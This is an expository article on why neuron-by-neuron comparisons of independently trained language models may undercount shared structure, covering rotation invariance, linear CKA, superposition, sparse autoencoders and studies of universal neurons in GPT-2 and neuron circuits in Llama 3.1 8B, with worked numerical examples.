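# Basis dependence in comparing neural networks: why matching neurons may undercount what independently trained models share

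## Neurons, directions and the ways of comparing two networks

A comparison of two neural networks is basis-dependent if its result changes with the axes used to describe the networks' internal activity. Language models that share an architecture and training text but differ in their seed, the random starting point of the training run, predict text about equally well. Yet in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched five such models for neurons that respond to the same inputs and found that only 1–5% of the neurons had counterparts in the others. The models may compute in different ways, or they may have a good deal in common that a neuron-by-neuron search, which is basis-dependent, cannot find.

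### Activation vectors and their axes

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. A vector of 1,000 numbers represents the input as a point in a 1,000-dimensional space, where each number is the point's position along one axis. The set of axes is called a basis.

Changing the axes does not move the points. If a surveyor turns a map grid by thirty degrees, the coordinates of a church and a mill change, but the distance between them stays the same. A rotation from one set of perpendicular axes to another keeps every length and angle. It is multiplication by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ = I. Such matrices are called orthogonal, and they include reflections and reorderings of the axes as well as rotations, as Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*.

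Some network layers have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture or the training treats certain axes differently from all other directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) use this distinction in *Toy Models of Superposition* to decide when it makes sense to ask what a single number in a layer stands for. In a layer with a privileged basis, there is some incentive for meaningful properties of the input to line up with the axes, though they may not. Without one, there is no reason to expect an axis to mean more than a direction picked at random. They reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of a privileged basis.

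### Which numbers are neurons

A transformer, the architecture of today's language models, contains layers of both kinds. Through the whole network runs the residual stream, a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) that every layer reads from and adds to by linear maps, which is to say by weighted sums. Among the layers attached to it are the multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs. Each of them computes

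MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the vector the layer reads from the residual stream, after its size is normalised. The matrix W_in and the offsets b_in turn x into a new list of numbers, and the function σ acts on each number separately. In the models that Gurnee and colleagues studied, σ is the GELU function, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. W_out and b_out then turn the list back into a vector of the same length as the residual stream, which the layer adds to the stream.

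The neurons are the numbers in the middle of the layer, σ(W_in x + b_in). Row j of W_in determines which inputs neuron j responds to, σ acts on each neuron separately, and column j of W_out determines what the neuron adds to the residual stream. GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons. The numbers in x and in the layer's output are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons.

The architecture singles out the axes of the MLP hidden layer, because σ acts along each of them separately. The residual stream has no such axes, because every component reads from it and writes to it through linear maps, which can absorb a change of axes. *ARO* (2026) describes how, in a common design that uses a normalisation called RMSNorm, one can rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that touches it to match, leaving the model's function exactly the same. Training can still leave traces of a preferred basis. Elhage,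 Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, observed coordinates with extreme values that a random choice of axes would not produce, and provisionally attributed these to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights.

Two arguments, one based on rotation and the other on superposition, suggest that matching neurons may undercount what models share, and they are easy to confuse. If two models hold the same information in the residual stream along different axes, comparing them coordinate by coordinate will miss it. But the 1–5% figure is a count of MLP neurons, whose axes the architecture fixes, so rotation of the residual stream cannot by itself explain that figure. For MLP neurons, the argument has to rely on superposition.

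### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as the text being in French or the previous token containing a comma. In their toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues describe each feature as having a direction in activation space. If features with directions a₁, a₂, … are present with strengths z₁, z₂, …, the activation vector is the sum z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … This is a hypothesis about networks, and the evidence they cite for it includes the well-known arithmetic of word vectors ("king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen").

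The definition of a feature is less settled than the formula. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and use the third. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second, any property that people can understand, is too narrow because a network might detect a regularity in chemistry that no chemist has noticed. The third is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes some agreement between networks part of what "feature" means.

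A neuron whose axis coincides with a feature's direction responds to that feature alone. Not every feature can have such a neuron if there are more features than neurons. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write this as

y = Az

where z lists the strengths of n features, y lists the activities of m neurons, and the columns of the matrix A are the feature directions. Superposition is the case m < n. A space of m dimensions has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, so some of the n directions must overlap, and the presence of one feature then looks like the faint presence of others. A single neuron will typically respond to several unrelated things.

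Overlap is worthwhile if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, it stored the two most important on separate axes and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlap also need not destroy information. Liu and colleagues cite a theorem from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. It shows that if at most k of the n features are active at once, and A roughly preserves distances between sparse vectors, the features' strengths can be recovered exactly from y. For random directions, an m on the order of k ln(n/k) is enough, which is 46 times a constant for ten active features out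 of a thousand.

The theorem assumes that A is known, and for a real network nobody knows it. Researchers therefore estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Liu and colleagues use,

ŷ = D·TopK(Ey)

The matrix E turns the activation vector into one score for each dictionary entry. TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary's directions, and D adds up the directions of the surviving entries, each weighted by its score. Training adjusts E and D to bring ŷ close to y. Each dictionary entry is an SAE latent and serves as an estimate of a feature. It may be a poor estimate, because the training objective rewards close reconstruction from few entries and doesn't take into account whatever features the network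 has. Liu and colleagues caution that SAEs trained on identical data can arrive at different decompositions.

### A ladder of comparisons

Suppose two networks process the same inputs. Let X be the matrix of one layer's activations in the first network, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be a matrix built the same way from the second network. Whether X and Y count as the same depends on which differences we disregard. Klabunde and colleagues make this precise by choosing a group of transformations, treating two representations as equivalent if some member of the group turns one into the other, and using a score that no member of the group can change. The usual groups can be ordered by how much difference they disregard.

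| Comparison | What one computes | What may differ between layers that match perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Best single match | for each neuron of X, its highest correlation with any neuron of Y | order and scale of the neurons; several may have the same partner |
| Permutation matching | smallest ‖X − YP‖ over all reorderings P | order of the neurons |
| Rotation | smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all Q with QᵀQ = I | the choice of perpendicular axes |
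| Any linear map | smallest ‖X − YL‖ over all matrices L | the axes, their angles and their scales |

Gurnee and colleagues compare individual neurons without combining them. For every neuron in one model, they looked for the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the others over 100 million tokens. From that correlation they subtracted the score that the same search gets after the other model's neurons are mixed by a random matrix. Two neurons of one model may match the same neuron in the other, and this kind of matching tends to make a wide layer look similar to everything. In an example from *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023), two networks of three neurons each have nothing in common, yet both get a perfect score against a third network with six neurons.

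Permutation matching removes this defect by pairing the neurons one to one so that total correlation is as high as possible. Since each partner can be used only once, the average correlation can never be higher than under best single matches. The ladder is therefore slightly irregular at this step, because permutation matching adds a correspondence between whole layers but puts a stricter condition on how neurons are matched. There are too many reorderings to try them all, but standard algorithms find the best one efficiently. Layers of unequal size have no one-to-one pairing, so Khosla and Williams propose soft matching, which can split a neuron's weight among several partners. If X has two neurons and Y has three, each neuron of X has a total weight of 1/2 and each neuron of Y has a total weight of 1/3, so a neuron of X might be matched to one partner with weight 1/3 and to another with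 weight 1/6. For layers of equal size, the result is an ordinary permutation.

Permutations of the axes are a strict subset of orthogonal transformations, so comparing networks up to rotation allows every match that permutation allows, and others besides. A pattern spread over forty neurons in one network may correspond to a pattern spread over forty neurons in the other, even if the neurons don't match one to one, provided that the cloud of activations has the same shape in both. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) hypothesizes that trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function up to a rotation of the residual stream.

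An unrestricted linear map may also stretch some directions, shrink others and drop some altogether. If it predicts X well from Y, this shows only that weighted sums of Y can recover what X contains. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) argue against comparisons this permissive. They acknowledge that the next layer could undo any invertible linear change, leaving what the network computes the same. But they argue that such a change affects training, because gradient descent learns fastest along the directions of greatest variance, and that those directions are similar across networks trained from different seeds. They also point out that if a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the sample, any score that ignores all invertible linear changes is the same for every full-rank representation, however different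 the representations are.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compared alignment by rotation with alignment by an unrestricted linear map, using synthetic pairs of 64-dimensional representations built to have a known correlation. Rotation recovered that correlation with an average error of −0.004. The linear map overestimated it by 0.063 on average, and gave 0.151 where the true value was 0.1. The data were artificial and their scales already evened out, which suits rotation, but a fit with more freedom would be expected to err in this direction.

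### Where linear CKA stands

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as a way to compare networks, reaches a score without fitting any map. After subtracting each neuron's mean activity, one computes

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared dot products between every neuron of one network and every neuron of the other, so it credits a relation wherever it occurs and does not ask for partners. There is an equivalent way to get the same number. For each network, make a table of the inner products between all pairs of inputs, which records how similar the network's activity is on any two of them, and then measure how well the two tables agree. In this form it is plain why no rotation of either network can change the score: a rotation keeps all lengths and angles,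 so it keeps every entry in the table. The score runs from 0 to 1, and as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes, uniform scaling leaves it unchanged too. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. Linear CKA therefore belongs on the rung of rotation and not on the rung above.

Kornblith and colleagues compared similarity scores on ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, expecting it to be the one at the same depth. They found the expected layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with several scores based on canonical correlation, which wholly or largely ignore stretching. The differences were much smaller in transformers, where all the scores did reasonably well.

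Two networks can also differ substantially despite a high linear CKA. The formula weights each direction by the variance along it, so a few high-variance directions can largely determine the score. In the 64-unit second-to-last layer of these ten-class classifiers, the part that two networks shared was only about ten-dimensional.

### Two neurons turned by 45 degrees

The measures give different results on an example small enough to check by hand. Network A has two neurons. On four inputs, the first has activities 1, 1, −1, −1 and the second has 1, −1, 1, −1. Network B has the same four points with the axes rotated by 45 degrees, so its first neuron is the sum of A's two neurons divided by √2, and its second is A's second neuron minus its first, divided by √2. Their activities are 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 and 0, −1.41, 1.41, 0.

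The correlation between A's first neuron and B's first neuron is 1/√2, or 0.71. No other pair has a higher correlation, and permutation matching also gives an average of 0.71. Each neuron therefore shares half its variance with its best match in the other network. For linear CKA, the four entries of YᵀX each have magnitude 2.83, and their squares sum to 32. The two norms in the denominator are 5.66 each, and their product is also 32, so the CKA score is 1.

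The gap widens as a direction spreads over more neurons. If a direction in one network is spread evenly over d uncorrelated neurons of equal variance in the other, its correlation with each neuron is 1/√d, which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.1 for a hundred.

The measures can also disagree the opposite way, with linear CKA falling while neuron matching stays perfect. If we take two copies of network A and triple the activity of the first neuron in one of them, every neuron still has a partner with a correlation of 1, because correlation does not depend on scale, but linear CKA falls to 0.78. Linear CKA is therefore not just a more lenient version of neuron matching.

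If the four points and their rotated copy are pairs of residual-stream coordinates, they could come from two transformers that compute exactly the same function. The rotation can't be dismissed as easily if the coordinates are MLP neurons, because σ acts on each axis separately and doesn't generally commute with a rotation.

Superposition can lower the scores on every rung of the ladder. Take three independent features of equal variance that are never negative and are rarely present together, and store them in two dimensions. Network A stores z₁ − z₂ in its first number and z₃ in its second. Network B stores z₁ − z₃ and z₂. Anyone who knows the arrangement can nearly always recover all three features from either network: in A, a positive first number means feature 1 and a negative one means feature 2. Yet linear CKA between the two is only 0.6, and the best linear map from A to B accounts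 for only two-thirds of B's variance. Telling z₁ from z₂ in network A takes a nonlinear step, which no rung includes. Liu and colleagues prove the general point for linear CKA and linear regression. They find that when the two networks' feature directions are random and independent of each other, and the m neurons are far fewer than the n features, linear CKA is roughly m/n, even though both networks encode exactly the same features. They acknowledge that the independence assumption matters. Networks with similar training may well arrange their features similarly, and then the score would fall less.

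### Four things that two networks may share

So far, "the same" has meant the same activations up to some change of axes. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four senses in which something may be universal across networks, and only some of them concern activations. Functional universality means that networks have the same input-output behaviour, as when two language models make the same next-token predictions. Algorithmic universality means that networks use the same intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues ask, for example, whether a transformer trained to sort strings always learns the same sorting procedure. Representational universality means that networks contain the same information, as when every model represents a token's absolute position in the text. Implementation universality means that networks have the same individual parts, such as a neuron in each model that responds to French.

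Neuron matching tests whether two networks share an implementation. Gurnee and colleagues observe that a match also implies a little functional universality, since each neuron is the end point of a subnetwork and the two subnetworks compute the same output. Rotations, linear maps and linear CKA give evidence about whether the networks represent the same information. Behaviour can be compared directly, without these methods, because each output number corresponds to the same next token in both models.

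Inferences from one sense of similarity to another are mostly weak. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two networks behave differently, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer alone accounts for the difference. But two networks with the same behaviour may still have dissimilar representations, so equal performance is no evidence that models trained from different seeds are alike inside. A low count of matching neurons is also no evidence that the models hold different information.

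Algorithmic universality is the hardest of the four to test for. It is close to mechanistic convergence, which means that independently trained networks carry out the same intermediate computations, whatever coordinates they use. None of the scores on the ladder measures it directly. For example, two programs can sort the same list, one by inserting items into place and the other by merging sorted halves, and their memory would look identical if you compared it only before and after the sort.

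## The view that matching neurons shows what networks share

The most direct reading of the 1–5% figure is that matching neurons measure what independently trained models share, and that the models share little. Gurnee and colleagues, who produced the figure, draw a narrower conclusion. But good arguments support the direct reading, and they are also reasons to compare models neuron by neuron.

Whether language models share the same parts affects how researchers study them. Working out by hand which parts of a model produce a given behaviour takes a lot of labour, but the results carry over to other models that contain the same parts. Gurnee and colleagues imagine that researchers might one day look up a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out a task, in something like a periodic table. They argue that if the details differ in every model, researchers would do better to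 put their effort into automated methods.

### The case for neurons

Each neuron carries out one step of the layer's computation. In the MLP formula, the layer's output is a constant plus a sum with one term for each neuron, so deleting a neuron deletes one term. If a direction runs across forty neurons, no single step in the layer computes its strength, because σ acts on each neuron separately. When two models have closely matching neurons, both compute nearly the same intermediate result, and the researcher did not have to construct it afterwards. This argument assumes that training uses the axes on which σ acts, but Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), whom Gurnee and colleagues cite, found that networks "do not converge to a unique basis".

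Researchers can also observe neurons directly. Two people who run the same model on the same text get the same activities. SAE latents come from a second network with its own seed, size and training objective, and whatever that network fails to reconstruct is missing from the comparison. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give this as one reason for returning to neurons. They add that SAEs can split one feature into several latents, and that applying them throughout a model's training takes extra computation.

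A match between neurons is also unlikely to occur by chance and easy to interpret. Over 100 million tokens, sampling noise has almost no effect on a correlation, so two neurons that correlate at 0.7 must be responding to related things. Reading the passages where the neurons are active can show what those things are. For example, one neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT2-medium activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. A linear CKA of 0.7 doesn't show what two layers both respond to, because it is a single number for the two whole layers.

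All this supports the conclusion that networks with matching neurons share something. But few matches show that networks share little only if each network represents everything it computes in individual neurons.

### How Gurnee and colleagues counted

Gurnee and colleagues used an existing set of GPT-2 replications, with five seeds at each of two sizes. They deliberately kept the architecture and the training text the same. They assumed that a new seed is the smallest possible change to a training run, so they expected models that differ in more than the seed to agree less. Their count would then be a rough upper bound for those models.

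The 100 million tokens came from the test portion of the Pile, a large public collection of text. For GPT2-medium, correlating every neuron in model a with every neuron in one other model involves nearly ten billion pairs. Storing all the activities would have taken 36 petabytes, so the correlations were calculated from running totals instead.

The score they gave to each neuron i is its excess correlation:

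ϱ_i = (1/|M|) Σ_m [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ̄(i, j) ]

Here m runs over the set M of other models, and j runs over the neurons of model m. The first term is neuron i's highest correlation with any of these neurons. The second term, the baseline, is neuron i's highest correlation with any entry of the randomly mixed layers. The mixing matrix is approximately a rotation. The mixed layers have as many entries as the original layers, so both searches have the same number of chances to find a good match.

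Suppose a neuron has a correlation of 0.8 with its best partner in each of the other models and 0.2 with the best random mixture. Its excess correlation is 0.6. A second neuron might have equally good partners but a correlation of 0.4 with the best random mixture, which gives an excess of 0.4. More of the second neuron's match would remain if model m had no meaningful axes. Excess correlation therefore measures agreement specific to the neuron axes and excludes agreement that appears equally well in a random basis.

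Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, while acknowledging that there is "no principled threshold". In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons met this threshold. (The paper gives this as 1.23%, although the division comes to 1.27%.) The score is an average over four models, so a neuron could qualify with good matches in three of them and a poor match in the fourth, but this seems to be uncommon. The gap between a neuron's best correlation in the most favourable model and in the least favourable one averaged 0.105 for universal neurons and 0.049 for neurons in general. A neuron without a good match in one model usually has none in the others. The most similar neurons also tended to be at similar depths in their networks.

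In GPT2-small, 4.16% of neurons were universal, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from a different family. That is about 1,530 of GPT2-small's 36,864 neurons, more than in the much larger GPT2-medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but they leave the question open. Size can't fully explain the differences, because Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and neurons per layer as GPT2-small. The two models differ in their training text, how they encode a token's position, and whether training used dropout, which randomly switches off some values.

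### What the universal neurons respond to

The universal neurons differ from the rest in ways that do not depend on the matching. Gurnee and colleagues looked at each neuron's pre-activation, the weighted sum that σ acts on, over all 100 million tokens. For universal neurons this is usually negative, so that σ brings it close to zero, and occasionally very positive. Its distribution has high skew (it is lopsided) and high kurtosis (much of its spread comes from rare extreme values), as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single uncommon property. The other neurons typically have a skew of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, the values for a Gaussian. This would fit the superposition view, in which a neuron adds up many unrelated features. Universal neurons also tend to have larger weights. Because training penalises large weights, Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that the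 neurons are important to the model.

To find out what the universal neurons detect, they first inspected many of them by hand, and then wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test divides the tokens into those with some property, such as containing a digit, and those without it. The test's score is the proportion of the neuron's variance that the division accounts for:

1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | no) + β Var(v | yes)] / Var(v)

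where v is the neuron's activity and β is the share of tokens with the property. If a neuron always had an activity of 2 on tokens that contain a digit and 0 on all others, its activity would not vary within either group, and the score would be 1.

Most universal neurons that could be classified belong to a few families. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word and occurs mainly in the first two layers. Some of these neurons respond to a single letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it; 18 of the 26 letters have at least one such neuron. Neurons in other families respond to the previous token, to the position in the text, or to grammatical properties such as negation and plurals. Some respond to subject matter, including one for medical text and separate ones for places in Canada, Japan and Latin America.

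Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the model's output. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores gives the neuron's direct effect on each token's score. Some neurons raise the scores of a set of related tokens, such as numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Others lower the scores of such a set. In all five GPT2-medium models, the first kind becomes more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until the second kind suddenly becomes the more common one near the end. Five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters have largely the same pattern.

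Even among neurons, counting matches misses some of the similarity that Gurnee and colleagues found. Their result concerns how many neurons of each kind a layer has, and doesn't require any neuron in one model to have a partner in another. The models may therefore agree closely on which layers do certain kinds of work while the individual neurons that do it differ.

The count can also make models look more alike than they are. Many universal neurons have near-duplicates in the same model, and 105 respond to the marker that opens a text. Several of them can have the same partner in another model, so the 1,253 universal neurons may represent considerably fewer distinct functions. Gurnee and colleagues found very few exact duplicates when they compared weights. One explanation they offer is that near-duplicates respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. The same may be true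 of matches between models, because two neurons with a correlation well below 1 can respond differently to rare inputs.

Gurnee and colleagues make a claim about shared components, not shared algorithms. They see the low count as further evidence that single neurons "are not the appropriate unit of analysis for most network behaviours", rather than as evidence that the models work differently. They warn that their focus on individual neurons leaves out most of what the network computes, and suggest repeating the experiment with a learned dictionary of features in place of neurons.

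### Universal neurons during training

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked the count during training. They calculated excess correlations over 5 million tokens for five seeds of GPT2-small at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps (a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way through training). They compared model a with each of the others separately and averaged the resulting percentages.

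| Training steps | Excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Lowering the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles the count, and raising it by 0.1 roughly halves it. The figure of a few per cent therefore depends partly on the threshold Gurnee and colleagues chose, though universal neurons remain a minority at every threshold in this range. The 5.71% is not directly comparable with the earlier 4.16% for GPT2-small. For the 5.71%, a neuron needs a good partner in only one other model to count for that pair, whereas for the 4.16% Gurnee and colleagues averaged its excess correlation over all four.

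At the 0.5 threshold, the models had 83% as many universal neurons at the first checkpoint as at the last. Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons emerge early. But they examined no checkpoint before 100,000 steps, so the data cannot show whether the neurons appeared in the first thousand steps or much later.

They also measured persistence, the probability that a neuron that is universal at one checkpoint is still universal at a later one. Persistence was above 80% overall and above 90% in the last two layers, and it was lowest in the layers just before the middle of the network. This suggests that the matches are not passing coincidences of training. But a neuron would count as persistent even if it later matched different neurons or responded to something else, because the measure records only whether it is still universal.

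Nandan and colleagues tested whether universal neurons matter to the model by setting their activities to zero while it ran. They measured how much worse the model's predictions became and how far its next-token probabilities moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, for the second. Removing universal neurons had a substantial effect on both measures, while removing non-universal neurons had very little. The effect was by far the largest for universal neurons in the first layer, which fits the finding by Gurnee and colleagues that neurons for particular words are concentrated in the first two layers. Every later layer depends on what these early neurons add to the residual stream.

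The comparison is hard to weigh because Nandan and colleagues do not give the number of neurons in the control group, and they report the sizes of the effects only in charts. The paper describes the control as removing "all non-universal neurons", which would be about 94% of the neurons in the MLP layers. If a language model predicted almost as well without them, that would be a remarkable discovery and strong evidence that universal neurons account for nearly all of what the MLP layers contribute to its predictions. If the control was a smaller sample, the result is much less surprising, because universal neurons tend to have large weights, and deleting an active one therefore removes more from the residual stream than deleting a typical non-universal neuron. A more informative control would remove the same number of non-universal neurons, from the same layers and with weights of similar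 size.

### Small circuits of neurons

The best recent evidence that neurons are useful units comes from studying a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than from matching neurons between models. Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons are needed to account for a particular behaviour of the model, and whether fewer SAE latents would be enough.

The behaviour was subject–verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each example was paired with one whose subject differed in number ("The secretary near the cars"), so the other verb form was correct. For each of four sentence patterns, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it. They measured the model's preference as the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the incorrect one.

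They began by estimating how much each unit contributes to this preference. One method, Integrated Gradients, moves a unit's activity in small steps from its value on the counterpart sentence to its value on the original, then multiplies the total change by the average rate at which the preference responds. The other method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. For a given sentence, it treats the effects of the nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers, which simplifies the network enough to trace contributions through it directly. With either method, the circuit consists of the units with the highest scores. A neuron counts separately for each token position where it is used.

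They then tested each circuit by replacing the activity of every unit outside it with that unit's average. The circuit's faithfulness is

[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where m is the average preference for the correct verb, C is the model with only the circuit intact, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every unit replaced by its average. A circuit that fully preserves the behaviour has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit replaced by averages and everything else left intact. The ideal value there is 0, which means that nothing outside the circuit can produce the behaviour.

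With Integrated Gradients, circuits of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents. With RelP, the gap between neurons and SAE latents disappeared. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, comparable to SAEs with eight times as many latents as input dimensions. In two Gemma 2 models, neurons were also competitive with SAE latents and far better than output coordinates.

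The hundredfold difference helps explain why neurons had a poor reputation in this area. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier researchers used the MLP's output as the "neuron" baseline for judging SAEs. That output consists of residual-stream coordinates, not neurons, so the comparison made neurons look worse than they are.

Arora and colleagues also traced how an instruction-tuned version of the model answers questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For this example they found 257 neurons with high scores, and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups, with labels such as "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening, weakening or reversing the activity of a whole group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital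 of another state. For most of 50 such questions, changing the activity of just one neuron made the model answer with the state instead of the capital.

The six groups correspond to categories that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a learned dictionary of features to find in a different model. This correspondence is suggestive, but it is between steps of reasoning, not neurons, and choosing the 23 neurons by their descriptions made it easier to find.

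The neurons in a small circuit also don't each have to stand for one thing. One of the highest-scoring neurons for subject–verb agreement had positive activity on the English pronoun "it" and negative activity on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Such a neuron can be indispensable to a behaviour without being a clean detector like those Gurnee and colleagues found among universal neurons.

The results of Arora and colleagues support the claim that neurons are real working parts within a model, which is one of the main reasons for matching them. But the study did not compare models trained from different seeds, so it does not show that the same parts recur. Two models could each handle agreement with a circuit of 200 neurons even if no neuron in one circuit had a counterpart in the other.

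## The view that networks share features but mix them differently across neurons

Two models could represent the same features and still have almost no matching neurons. This would happen if each neuron responded to a mixture of features and the mixtures differed from model to model. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, and Liu and colleagues argue that comparing neurons would then underestimate what the models share. The argument runs as follows:

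1. Networks represent more features than they have neurons, so at least some neurons have to respond to several features.
2. Networks trained alike from different seeds represent largely the same features.
3. Each seed leads to a different packing, that is, a different way of distributing the features over the neurons.
4. A neuron match therefore compares one mixture of features with another, and two neurons can correlate weakly even if both networks represent every feature involved.

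If counting matched MLP neurons understates what two networks share, the explanation has to be that neurons mix features. Rotation can't explain a low count, because the activation function σ fixes the neurons' axes. The order of the neurons is arbitrary, but a search over all pairs already allows for that.

Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks mix features even where the axes are privileged. They trained networks with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 inputs. The neurons used ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the inputs were always nonzero, each neuron handled a single feature. When each input was nonzero only once in a thousand cases, every neuron mixed many features.

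### Evidence for the premises

In toy networks, researchers know the features and can see that they outnumber the neurons. The evidence from language models is less direct. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, point out that Llama 3 8B scores more than 128,000 possible next tokens from a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the directions for different tokens must overlap. For MLP neurons, the main evidence is instead that many of them respond to unrelated things, and this has other possible explanations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that neurons also look mixed if the feature directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the axes. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a review, cites a proof by Lecomte and colleagues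 that random initialisation can put several features on one neuron even if there are more neurons than features. Matching would still compare mixtures if neurons were mixed without any shortage of space, so the conclusion about undercounting doesn't depend entirely on superposition.

Longon and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both assume that networks share features when they write the activities of two networks as different linear functions of the same list of feature strengths. When Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks on 64 features, the assumption held better for large networks than for small ones. Both networks in a pair represented nearly all the features when they had 32 neurons each, but they had few represented features in common when they had 8. Nobody can check the assumption directly in a language model, because that would require a complete list of the model's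 features. The assumption is also close to what the comparison is supposed to find out. The argument can therefore show that networks with few matching neurons could still share features, but it is not independent evidence that they do.

The same toy networks test whether networks trained from different seeds distribute features differently across neurons. Each network had to reproduce its input through a smaller layer of ReLU neurons. Each feature was present 10% of the time, and some features mattered more than others. Longon and colleagues selected the features that both networks represented, listed how strongly each neuron weighted them, and looked for the most similar list in the other network. Almost every neuron's best match had a correlation below 0.5. The result is relevant to MLP layers because these neurons have a ReLU, but the toy features were independent of each other, unlike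 features of real text.

### Four features in two units

The effect of different packings is easiest to see in an example with four features, f₁ to f₄. They are never negative, each is usually zero, and they are interchangeable, meaning that all of them have the same variance v and any two have the same covariance c. Two networks each store them in two linear units:

- Network A has a₁ = f₁ − f₂ and a₂ = f₃ − f₄.
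- Network B has b₁ = f₁ − f₃ and b₂ = f₂ − f₄.

If only one feature is active, with strength s, the units have these values:

| Active feature | Network A (a₁, a₂) | Network B (b₁, b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | (s, 0) | (s, 0) |
| f₂ | (−s, 0) | (0, s) |
| f₃ | (0, s) | (−s, 0) |
| f₄ | (0, −s) | (0, −s) |

No two rows in a column are the same, so we can tell from either network which feature is active and how strongly. The two networks therefore hold the same information on these inputs.

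Now compare the units. The covariance of a₁ and b₁ has four terms:

Cov(f₁ − f₂, f₁ − f₃) = v − c − c + c = v − c

Each unit has a variance of 2(v − c), so the correlation between a₁ and b₁ is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for a₂ and b₂, and −0.5 for the pairs (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₁). Each unit therefore shares only a quarter of its variance with its best partner.

Combining the units linearly helps only a little. Since a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated, the best linear map from A explains 0.5² + 0.5², or half, of the variance in each of b₁ and b₂. For linear CKA, the squares of the four cross-covariances sum to 4(v − c)², and the product of the two norms in the denominator is 8(v − c)², so the score is 0.5.

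The table shows why no linear map can do better. It would have to send (s, 0) to (s, 0), and therefore (−s, 0) to (−s, 0). But (−s, 0) represents f₂ in network A, and network B represents f₂ as (0, s). A nonlinear rule avoids this problem. With one feature active at a time, b₁ is exactly ReLU(a₁) − ReLU(a₂).

No unit in this example would count as universal, because a unit needs an excess correlation above 0.5 and the highest correlation is 0.5 before subtracting the random baseline. If we compute the baseline by mixing B's units with a random rotation, the best correlation with a₁ is about 0.32 on average, which leaves an average excess of about 0.18.

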